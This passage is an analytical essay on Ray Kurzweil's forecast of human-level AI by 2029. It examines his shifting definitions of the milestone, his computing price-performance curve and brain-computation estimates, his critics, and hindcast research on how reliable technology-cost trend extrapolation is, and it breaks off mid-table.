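# Long-range technology forecasts from trend extrapolation: Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI and the record of such forecasts

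## Kurzweil's forecast and the terms needed to judge it

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting technology in which the forecaster takes a quantity with a long record of measurements, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, and estimates its future values by assuming it will keep changing as it has so far. Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 is probably the best-known example. Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, and now works on AI at Google. He published the date in 1999 and has kept to it since.

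He also gives a date of 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, when people will merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times over. The 2029 forecast concerns what machines can do by themselves and doesn't depend on that merger.

### The forecast from 1999 to 2026

The 2029 date comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in January 1999, which set out Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. His main prediction about machine intelligence concerned the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As Kurzweil describes the test in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), human judges exchange text messages with an AI and with other humans, and may ask about anything they wish. The AI passes if the judges can't tell after a certain time which respondent it was. In 1999 Kurzweil expected that by 2019 there would be frequent reports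 of computers passing the test, though not under rigorous conditions. He expected that by 2029 machines would pass routinely, while people would still argue about how machine and human intelligence compare.

In a March 1999 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil predicted a different achievement for the same year. He said that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain, record every detail that matters to how it processes information, and re-create those processes in a computer.

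Kurzweil repeated the Turing-test forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. By his own account, few specialists agreed with him at first. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he recalled a Stanford conference of about a thousand people where the average estimate was a hundred years and nobody expected success within thirty. He was speaking more than two decades later, so the figures deserve some caution. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil points out that the consensus on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, reached his date in May 2022 and later moved as early as 2026.

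In June 2024 Kurzweil reaffirmed his 2029 date for AGI (artificial general intelligence) after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, interpreted one of his interviews as postponing it, perhaps to 2032. In an e-mail that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil said he had neither revised nor redefined his prediction, and that he still defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". He explained that his remark to the interviewer, the journalist Steven Levy, was about writing at the level of the best human poets, a higher bar that might take longer. Marcus maintained his own prediction that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

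Kurzweil's most recent statement comes from HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco in April 2026. Future Nexus quotes him as saying that AGI will happen "certainly by the latest, by 2029". *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*, a report by 차 (Cha Min-ju) in the Korean daily Kookmin Ilbo, gives the same deadline. The newspaper, not Kurzweil, explains AGI as a system that understands situations as people do, learns by itself and solves complex problems in many fields.

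Kurzweil has kept the date at 2029 throughout, but how he uses it has shifted a little. In the radio interview he said he had worked out that the machines would arrive in 2029, but also that they would probably come sooner. At HumanX in 2026 he gave the year as an outer limit. A best guess leaves a good chance that the event comes later, while an outer limit leaves almost none, so a late arrival would be much stronger evidence against the 2026 statement than against a best guess.

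The lead time, the interval between making a forecast and the date it refers to, has changed much more. It was thirty years for the 1999 book and three for the HumanX statement. Someone who says in 2026 that AGI will come by 2029 can judge from existing chatbots. Only the older statements test whether anyone can date such an event decades ahead, and repeating them later doesn't add long-range forecasts to the record.

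### Different events under one date

A milestone is an event that a forecast dates, such as a machine passing a Turing test. Kurzweil saw early on that this milestone would be hard to recognise. *Passing the Turing Test*, a text from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, opens with an invented news story in which scientists announce that a program has passed and an old critic of the field admits defeat. Kurzweil then says that a real pass will almost certainly not be reported that way.

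The forecast is also harder to judge because Kurzweil has described the milestone in several ways. In a podcast conversation that seems to date from 2025, he set a more demanding standard than the Turing test or the definition he sent to Marcus, describing AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". This wording comes from TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a summary on the broadcaster's site written by software and edited by people, so it is less reliable than an e-mail in Kurzweil's own words.

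| What machines can do by 2029 | Where Kurzweil put it this way | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test | Books of 1999, 2005 and 2024 | A person in a text conversation |
| Re-create the processes of a scanned brain | Newspaper interview, 1999 | The person scanned |
| Do anything a human can do | Radio interview, June 2024 | Humans, with no stated limit to mental work |
| Do any cognitive task an educated human can | E-mail, June 2024 | An educated person |
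| Do what an expert in every field can do, all at once | Podcast, about 2025 | Experts in all fields together |

These are different events, and one could happen years before another. Judges in a Turing test see only the answers to the questions they have time to ask. A program might convince them for an evening and still be unable to carry out months of research, a cognitive task that educated people do perform. A machine could also meet the definition in the e-mail but fail the Turing test because nobody had built it to hide its abilities. Kurzweil himself observes that a program able to solve any mathematical problem instantly would reveal itself as a machine unless it pretended to be less intelligent than it was. Turing also left open how to run the test, and Kurzweil considers the version he agreed to for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor much harder than others.

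The phrase "any cognitive task an educated human can" is ambiguous. It could mean the tasks that one educated person can do, such as a lawyer who knows no chemistry, and a machine would then need good general abilities and one profession. It could also mean every task that some educated person can do. The machine would then need law, chemistry and everything else, which is close to being an expert in every field, a standard no human has met. The comparison with the best poets suggests that Kurzweil wants to leave out the very top of each field, but it doesn't settle which reading he intends.

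Kurzweil might reply that the differences matter little because the abilities will arrive together. In the 2024 book he argues that passing a valid Turing test requires human language and common sense, and that an AI at that level will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. That is also a prediction, and so far abilities have arrived at different times. Programs beat the best Go players years before any program could sustain a general conversation. A supporter and a critic could therefore look at the same machine in 2029 and reach opposite verdicts, both using Kurzweil's own words. The Turing test is the fair standard for the thirty-year forecast, since that is what he published in 1999. The e-mail is the best standard for AGI because he wrote it to explain what he meant.

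### Curves and thresholds

None of these milestones is a quantity that anyone can plot year by year. Kurzweil's graph, which runs from 1939 to 2023, instead shows the price-performance of computing, the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This is his trend metric, the quantity whose past values a forecaster extends.

The metric has grown exponentially, meaning it has multiplied by about the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Kurzweil (2000), in *The age of spiritual machines*, the paperback of the 1999 book, illustrates such growth with the story of an inventor who asks for one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the previous number on each square after that. The eleventh square then holds 1,024 grains, the twenty-first about a million and the thirty-first about a billion. On an ordinary graph, the early values are too small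 to see and the late ones run off the page. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, all the values lie on one straight line that can be extended with a ruler.

The steepness of that line depends on the doubling time. If the metric stands at N₀ today and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Kurzweil puts the doubling time of price-performance at about sixteen months. He also writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005. The two figures are consistent, because a factor of 11,200 is about thirteen and a half doublings, which take about eighteen years at sixteen months each.

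To turn the trend line into a date, the forecaster needs a threshold, the value of the metric at which he assumes the milestone will occur. Kurzweil told Science Friday that his was about a trillion calculations per second. A metric that stands at N₀ and doubles every T years will reach a threshold K in T × log₂(K/N₀) years. For example, a metric that stands at 1 and doubles every two years will reach a threshold of 32 after five doublings, or ten years. If the true requirement turns out to be 64, the date slips by only two years. This tolerance of error is a strength of the method, because a forecaster can misjudge the requirement badly and still name roughly the right decade. It holds only while the growth continues, and only if reaching some value of the metric is enough to bring the milestone about.

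Growth may not continue, because many quantities follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a limit. Suppose that 1 per cent of households own a new device and the share at first doubles every year. Pure doubling gives 2, 4 and 8 per cent over the next three years. A standard S-curve with its ceiling at 100 per cent gives 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from doubling in a survey with ordinary sampling error. By the seventh year, doubling gives an impossible 128 per cent, while the S-curve gives 56. Since the early data fit both curves well, the forecaster needs other evidence about the ceiling.

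Kurzweil's answer is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance makes it easier to design the next. In his account, when one kind of hardware reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced relays and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He expects the same to happen when transistors reach their physical limits. The past replacements are good evidence that a trend can continue after one technology reaches its limits, but much weaker evidence that the next replacement will be ready on time.

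### Extending a curve and dating an event

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 combines two claims that can fail separately. The first is that a dollar will buy a certain amount of computing by then. Anyone can check this by looking up a machine's price and speed, though there is some argument over which calculations to count. The second is that machines will match human intelligence once computing is that cheap. More price-performance data cannot confirm this, because the data do not measure intelligence. Computing could become cheaper exactly as he predicted while machines still lacked a method of learning or the right data. Prices could also stop falling, and better programs could still reach human-level intelligence early on existing hardware.

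There is a real link between cheap computing and machine ability, and Kurzweil has a good example of it from his own life. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network with a single layer, told him that stacking many layers would overcome its limitations. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tried it, and for decades networks with many layers needed more computing power and more training examples than researchers had. Between 1969 and 2016, by Kurzweil's figures, the price-performance of computing rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion, and in the 2010s layered networks began to solve problems that no other method had solved. The episode is strong evidence that cheap computing was necessary, but weaker evidence that a particular amount is sufficient, since training data grew over the same period and nobody in 1964 could have said how much computing the idea would need.

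Another story in the book shows how loosely the timing of events can follow a smooth curve. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and cognitive science at MIT, judged that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away. Google presented one the next month. Kurzweil tells this story to show that experts underrate progress, and Poggio did underrate it. But the price of computing did not change unusually that autumn, so even a perfect copy of Kurzweil's graph would not have given anyone a reason to predict November.

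The two kinds of claim also need different scoring. For a measured quantity, the usual check compares the forecaster's errors with those of a baseline, a simple rule that takes no insight. A weather forecaster whose predictions for tomorrow miss by two degrees on average has shown no skill if the rule "same as today" also misses by two degrees. Events have baselines as well. Someone who predicted every January from 1950 on that no machine would pass the Turing test that year would have been right for decades without knowing anything about computers. So a percentage of correct predictions, such as the 86 per cent that Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* reports from Kurzweil's own assessment, means little unless one knows how hard the predictions were.

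When forecasters state probabilities, one can also check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level. Checking this takes many forecasts, and the 2029 date is only one. Kurzweil also gave no probability for it, although his word "certainly" in 2026 suggests a figure close to 100 per cent. If AGI arrived in 2031, that certainty would have been a mistake, but the miss would count much less against someone who had given 60 per cent for 2029. The 1999 forecast would have missed by two years in thirty, which is still much closer than the average estimate of a hundred years that Kurzweil remembers from Stanford.

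## How the 2029 date is derived from the falling cost of computing

Kurzweil gets from a graph of computer prices to a date for human-level AI in five steps, which he spread over several books and essays. In order, the steps are as follows.

1. The price-performance of computing has grown exponentially since at least 1939, through several kinds of hardware.
2. It will go on growing at least as fast.
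3. The human brain performs roughly 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) calculations per second.
4. A computer costing $1,000 will therefore match the brain's calculating power around 2023.
5. Software that uses this power as well as the brain does will follow by 2029.

The fourth step follows from the first three by arithmetic, so only the other four need evidence. Kurzweil's fullest account is his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which lists the main dates his curve produces. On that list, a thousand dollars buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049, but there is no entry for 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has a list that repeats the 2023 date and also leaves out 2029.

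The curve by itself only gives a date for a cheap machine with enough raw power. The other six years come from a separate judgment about software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil separated the two, saying that many observers accepted his forecast of brain-level hardware in about twenty years, but that the software was "more controversial". A list of his predictions in Computerwoche, a German computing paper, also separates them, with the $1,000 machine in 2020, a simulation of the entire brain in 2025 and machine intelligence equal to ours in 2030. These even five-year steps look more like rounded judgments than values read off a graph.

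### The law of accelerating returns

In 2001, Kurzweil supported the first step with a plot of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. They covered five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the points followed a curve that bent upwards. He estimated that the computing speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

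He explains the growth with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W. He also assumes that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of the computers they design with, dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

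A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. Kurzweil gets the upward bend by adding that world spending on computers also rises exponentially, which raises the growth rate. The result is a double exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

The model is sensitive to the assumption that knowledge, W, grows at a rate exactly proportional to computing power. If discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and dW/dt is proportional only to the square root of W, then at constant spending W grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If dW/dt is proportional to a power of W even slightly above one, the equation produces infinite knowledge at a finite date. Kurzweil works through this case in the 2005 appendix and rejects it because matter and energy are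 finite. He calls his own assumption conservative, since innovations multiply each other's effects, but he has no data on how much harder or easier each improvement was than the one before. The model therefore shows how exponential growth could arise, but evidence that it did, or that it will last, has to come from the record of actual machines.

Kurzweil accepts that any single kind of hardware follows an S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 at the latest, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. But he thought the overall trend in computing would continue, as it had through at least four earlier changes of hardware. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. He thought computing was more than a century away from the ultimate limits set by matter and energy.

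That record shows that the trend can continue after one technology reaches its limits, but four successions are too few to show how long the next might take. Kurzweil could also identify each successor only after it had replaced the previous technology. A ten-year delay in the next succession would make little difference to a graph covering a century and a half, but it would move the 2029 date to 2039.

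Dan Luu, a software engineer who compared the records of well-known futurists, criticises Kurzweil's curve. He says Kurzweil plotted a number of points from the silicon era, added one much older point from before silicon, and fitted what appears to be a cubic. The old point pulls such a curve far down in the past, which makes it rise steeply in the future, and Kurzweil then treated the upward bend as a double exponential. Luu also recalls that growth was fast around 2000 because chip makers were racing to beat a shared industry timetable. Engineers expected the burst to be temporary and thought smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu says that even undergraduates heard about this in class, and that Kurzweil missed it because he looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was driving it.

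Luu's point about the cubic doesn't fit the 2001 essay, where Kurzweil prints an explicit double-exponential formula and describes machines from the whole century. Luu discusses computer cost and transistor size together, so he may have had a different graph in mind. His doubts about the acceleration are much better founded, and Kurzweil's later figures support them. On Science Friday in 2024, Kurzweil called his graph "an absolutely straight line", which means a constant doubling time. His values for the two ends of the line imply a doubling about every eighteen months between 1939 and 2023. (He also described the total rise as 75-quadrillionfold, about four times what those values allow, but correcting this changes the doubling time by less than a month.) The 2001 formula implies that computing would become about 220,000 times cheaper between 2005 and 2023, while the 2024 book gives a figure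 of 11,200. Luu's criticism is therefore a reason to doubt the words "at least as fast" in the second step, but a much weaker reason to doubt that growth has been exponential.

Kurzweil also applies the law to all technology and to biological evolution, and critics suspect him of choosing examples that fit. In the LessWrong discussion *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, one reader objected that the reviewer's version of this charge was of little use without three examples. Luu gives one, life expectancy. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the real increase at the time at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide increase due to the removal of causes of unusually early death. This failed forecast is little evidence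 about chips, but it does mean that the computing forecast must be justified by computing data alone, not by a universal law.

### How many calculations a brain performs

For the third step Kurzweil multiplies three numbers. In the 2001 essay he takes 100 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 connections for each neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

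The first two numbers are estimates of things that anatomists can count. A connection between neurons doesn't do arithmetic the way a processor does, so the third number is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the connection. That amount depends on how close the imitation has to be.

In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil puts the requirement at 10¹⁶ calculations per second if the computer only has to reproduce the function of each brain region. If it must also reproduce the important details of how every neuron and connection responds, he allows 1,000 calculations for each of 100 signals per second in every connection, which raises the total to 10¹⁹. In 2001 he cites the roboticist Hans Moravec and a working simulation of part of the human auditory system, built by the engineer Lloyd Watts, for the view that an efficient simulation needs about a thousandth of the computation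 the neurons could theoretically perform. If that held for the whole brain, the requirement would fall to about 2 × 10¹³.

| Kurzweil's figure | Calculations per second | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 essay | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Match the capacity of all connections |
| 2001 essay, with the saving for efficient simulation | About 2 × 10¹³ | Reproduce results with economical programs |
| 2005 appendix, lower figure | 10¹⁶ | Reproduce the function of each region |
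| 2005 appendix, higher figure | 10¹⁹ | Reproduce every neuron and connection in detail |
| 2024 radio interview | About 10¹² | "What human beings could do" |

When Kurzweil mentioned a trillion on Science Friday, he was describing a graph of calculations per second per dollar, so he may have meant a trillion for every dollar. For $1,000, the sum he used in his earlier calculations, that makes 10¹⁵, ten times below his lower figure from 2005. A trillion in total would be 10,000 times below that figure. The per-dollar reading is more plausible because, by his own numbers, a $1,000 machine passed a trillion around 2013, so he could hardly have used that threshold to arrive at 2029.

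Even on this reading, the derivation has changed. In 2001 and 2005, Kurzweil expected the hardware in 2023, which left six years for the software. In the interview, the hardware reaches the threshold in 2029, leaving no time for the software to catch up. The arithmetic is also loose. Going from 2023's 135 billion calculations per dollar to a trillion takes just under three doublings, or about four years at sixteen months each, so the trend would cross the threshold in 2027. Kurzweil may have left steps out of a short radio answer that he would supply in print. But the threshold, the growth rate and the allowance for software all changed between 2001 and 2024 while the date stayed the same, so the date can't depend very closely on any of them.

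### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil answers doubts about his brain estimate by arguing that exponential growth makes the date less sensitive to errors in it. If matching the brain takes f times as much computing power as he assumed, the date slips by log₂(f) doubling times, so an estimate that is 100 times too low delays it by 6.6 doublings. That is 8 years if the doubling time is 1.2 years, the figure his 2001 formula gives for the year 2000, and 17 years if it is 2.5 years.

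Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001 in reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that tubules, fine structures inside neurons, perform quantum computing. Kurzweil saw no evidence for this. He added that even if the tubules made each neuron a thousand times more complex, the hardware would arrive only about nine years later. His delays are shorter than a constant doubling time would give because he assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

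| Threshold too low by a factor of | Doublings needed | Delay if T = 1.2 years | Delay if T = 2.5 years | Kurzweil's estimate in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 8 years | 17 years | About 6 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 12 years | 25 years | About 9 years |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 24 years | 50 years | 17 years |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 36 years | 75 years | About 24 years |

Kurzweil's two figures from 2005 differ by a factor of 1,000, so that is the realistic factor to consider. On his accelerating curve, it moves the hardware date from 2023 to about 2031 or 2032. At a constant 2.5 years per doubling, it moves the date by 25 years, nearly the whole lead time of the 1999 forecast, so the defence works well only while computing improves quickly.

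An error in the growth rate moves the date more than an error in the brain estimate, because it recurs in every doubling. According to the 2001 formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, 22.9 doublings short of the brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶. The formula's accelerating curve reaches that level before the end of 2023. With a constant doubling time of 1.2 years, the date would be 2027; with eighteen months, 2034; and with two years, 2045. Some critics dispute the number of calculations in a neuron, but changing the brain estimate by a factor of ten moves the date by only about four years at the fastest of these constant rates and less than seven at the slowest.

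The result also depends on two less visible choices, the first of which is the price of the machine. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach the capacity of the brain by 2010, a decade or more before computers costing $1,000, and the first machine to pass a Turing test could be a supercomputer. A budget a thousand times larger buys about as much extra computing power as ten doublings in computing per dollar. The date for cheap machines might still be the relevant one if progress depends on thousands of researchers having enough computing power to try out ideas. That is a reasonable theory of how people develop software, but Kurzweil's curve is not evidence for or against it.

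The other choice is what to count as a calculation. For the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil counts the simple operations of neural networks, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than the general-purpose operations of an ordinary processor. He estimates that this saves about six years. If he had counted ordinary operations throughout, his hardware date would have been about 2029 instead of 2023, and the software would have come later still. The choice is defensible, since a machine that imitates the brain would mostly perform the simpler operations, but it moves the date by as much as his entire allowance for software.

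### From hardware to software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil grants that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He describes two ways to get the software. The first is to build programs that learn from documents. He expected computers to read and understand text by the second decade of the century, and people could then have them read all the world's books and journals.

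The second, which he found the most compelling, is to copy the design of the brain. Researchers would begin with thin slices of frozen brains and better versions of existing scanners. By about 2030, they would send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living brain to record every connection from close up. Kurzweil bases the 2030 date on the falling cost of computing and the shrinking size of machines, which he estimates at a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade.

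These plans fit 2029 better than the price curve does. Kurzweil expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and connections in the third decade of the century, and in his 1999 newspaper interview he had dated the re-creation of a scanned brain to 2029. He may therefore have based the software date partly on trend extrapolation too, though from trends in scanning and miniaturisation. The date also depends on his judgment, which no graph supports, that scientists will understand the brain soon after they can see all of it. His main example, Watts's auditory model, shows that such understanding is possible for one well-studied system. It does not show how quickly scientists will understand the hundreds of specialised regions that he counts in the brain.

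His attempt to measure software progress has a similar gap. To show that software improves exponentially, he compares speech-recognition programs from 1985, 1995 and 2000. The price fell from $5,000 to $50 and the vocabulary grew from 1,000 to 100,000 words. But he rates accuracy, which a user would care about most, only as "poor", "fair" and "good", so a forecaster can't use it to project when a machine will understand speech as well as a person.

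Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized this fifth step in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. The research project AI Impacts outlines their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or something equivalent that engineers build from scratch, and they thought none of the three likely by 2045. In their view, duplicating a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave.

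They expected slow progress mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that appears in The Dish's blog post *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. This corresponds to the case in Kurzweil's model where discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates. Knowledge of the brain could then grow slowly even if the price of computing fell exactly as he forecast.

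In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer such objections, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. The complaint is fair, but it does not address the complexity brake itself.

The 2001 essay gives a more substantial answer. The human genome holds about a billion bytes of information, much of it redundant, and Kurzweil estimates that the brain's initial design takes up only about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The detail of an adult brain must then come from repeated patterns and learning. This is a good argument that scientists won't keep finding new layers of design forever, but it can't be used to estimate how long the search will take. Even a short piece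 of information can be hard to find, such as a twelve-character password, which someone may never guess.

AI Impacts considers the dispute unresolved because Allen gave too little support for his claims about the speed of progress. Settling it would require comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI are advancing and how far they have to go. Kurzweil needs such measures too. He estimates how much computing power a brain requires and extrapolates a trend to that level, but he has no similar estimate or trend for the understanding that his fifth step requires.

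Since 2011 the greatest progress has come from building systems from scratch. Engineers train large neural networks on huge quantities of text, without a detailed map of the brain. This approach is much closer to Kurzweil's reading machines than to his scanning robots. Allen and Greaves were too pessimistic in expecting the complexity brake to slow this kind of work too. Kurzweil can fairly claim that cheap computing made such networks affordable. But in his 2024 book he credits new algorithms and very large data sets with breakthroughs such as programs that write essays and pass bar exams. His price curve measures neither algorithms nor data, and the brain scans he had considered the best route to the software contributed little.

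## Tests of trend extrapolation on past technology data

Kurzweil's date for cheap brain-level hardware depends mostly on whether computing keeps improving at its past rate. Nobody can check that in advance, but researchers can test the same method on technologies whose later costs they already know. They do this with hindcasts, which are forecasts made only from data up to a past date and then compared with what followed. Since 2013, J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute, and several colleagues have run thousands of hindcasts on products ranging from transistors to beer.

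### How a hindcast works

Suppose a researcher has the cost of a product for every year from 1970 to 1990. She starts in 1975, using only the six costs from 1970 to 1975, and works out the average yearly change. She extends that rate to each year from 1976 to 1990 and records the error in each of the fifteen forecasts. She then repeats the process from 1976, using the costs from 1971 to 1976, and so on. By the time she has done this for 1989, she has made 120 forecasts from 21 years of data.

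Predicting later data from earlier data is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data. For example, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas, including one from the economist William Nordhaus that combined the effects of time and production. It fitted the earlier data well but made large and erratic errors on later data, so they left it out of the final comparison.

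Researchers usually measure the errors in logarithms, so that a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half. In the natural logarithms used below, an error of 0.7 means a factor of two and an error of 2.3 means a factor of ten.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy and colleagues collected inflation-adjusted costs for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They use "Moore's law" broadly, for any cost that falls by the same percentage every year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. If cost falls 20 per cent per doubling, a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000.

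Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind, with a slightly larger gap at long lead times. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. If cost falls exponentially at rate a, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then

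cost ∝ e^(−at) and production ∝ e^(gt), so cost ∝ production^(−a/g)

The last expression is Wright's law with an exponent of a/g, and data on transistors fit this closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the log cost of a transistor fell by 0.498 a year while log cumulative production rose by 0.582, a ratio of 0.86. Their direct estimate of the exponent was 0.85, which means each doubling of cumulative production made transistors about 45 per cent cheaper.

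Lafond and colleagues ran their own hindcasts on 51 products, using actual production figures for the forecast years in Wright's law, which a real forecaster would not have. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Part of the reason is that Wright's law uses cumulative production, which smooths out good and bad years. By their formula, if annual production grows by about 10 per cent a year with random swings, the growth rate of cumulative production has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth rate of annual production. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly constant rate and adds little information to a forecast based on time alone.

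The choice between the laws matters a great deal if production stops growing. A forecaster who extends the price of computing by date assumes that the price will keep falling with time alone. If Wright's law describes the cause, the price falls because manufacturers keep making more, and it would fall more slowly if they stopped expanding production. Nagy and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations because their data had too few cases where production didn't grow exponentially. Earlier studies conflict. Lafond and colleagues mention one by Stephan Alberth, in which Wright's law did far better than a time trend, and another by Christopher Magee and colleagues, in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, didn't grow exponentially. Falling prices may also cause production to grow, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

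Wright's law also requires forecasters to make more choices, such as whether makers of different designs, or in different countries, learn from one another's production. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, shows that reasonable choices lead to very different cost projections even at the same rate of learning. Moore's law needs no such choices and no forecast of production, so it is more convenient for predicting what something will cost in a given year, as long as the industry carries on much as before.

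### How forecast errors grow with lead time

A forecaster also needs to know how far off a trend extrapolation is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the likely error and tested it on 53 technologies.

They begin by treating the trend differently from someone who draws a line through a graph. With a fixed line, each year's deviation is temporary. If a shortage of silicon makes solar modules 20 per cent dearer than the line for one year, the forecaster expects next year's price to drop back to it. Farmer and Lafond instead assume that log cost follows a random walk with drift:

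y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In this model, next year's fall starts from the price after the shortage, so the shock raises every later price as well. After τ years, τ shocks have accumulated, and because they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the lead time because some shocks cancel others.

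There is another source of error. The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from m past yearly changes. The average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. She then applies the same mistaken rate in every one of the τ years, so the mistake grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². Adding the two sources gives

variance of the forecast error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

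With only five past changes and a lead time of twenty years, the shocks contribute 20 to the bracket and the uncertain drift contributes 80. With 33 past changes, the drift's contribution falls to 12. A long record therefore helps a great deal with long-range forecasts, but no amount of past data removes the shocks still to come. (The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data. That doubles the variance when m is 5 and hardly matters when m is 60.)

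Farmer and Lafond set m at five to make as many test forecasts as possible. They made 6,391, with lead times of up to twenty years. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They found no significant bias for lead times up to eleven years. At longer lead times, costs tended to fall slightly less than the trend implied.

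They attribute the extra error to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unusually good year to follow another good year, and of a bad year to follow another bad one. In their extended model, a surprise of size v changes the cost by v this year and by a further θv next year, so its lasting effect is (1 + θ)v. A forecaster who treats the yearly changes as independent misses this and draws the band too narrow. Lafond and colleagues give a simple correction for long records and long lead times, which is to multiply the variance by

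(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

At θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the errors, this factor is 1.9 and the band becomes 38 per cent wider.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the hindcasts, so the size of the errors is not an independent test of the model. When they estimated θ for each technology separately and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, which would widen the band by about 21 per cent. A single value of θ did fit all twenty lead times, though, which was not guaranteed. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. Something else, such as drifts that change over time, could be causing part of the extra error. A careful forecaster would use the wider band whatever the cause.

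### Solar modules, coal and nuclear power

The formula is useful for computing because computing's drift is large compared with its noise. The table below gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates for six products. The last two columns come from applying their formula to a forecast ten years ahead, without the correction for autocorrelation and with one standard deviation as the typical error.

| Product | Years of data | Drift per year | Noise K | Forecast change in ten years | Typical error |
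|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | About 150 times cheaper | Factor of 2.4 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | About 90 times cheaper | Factor of 3.9 |
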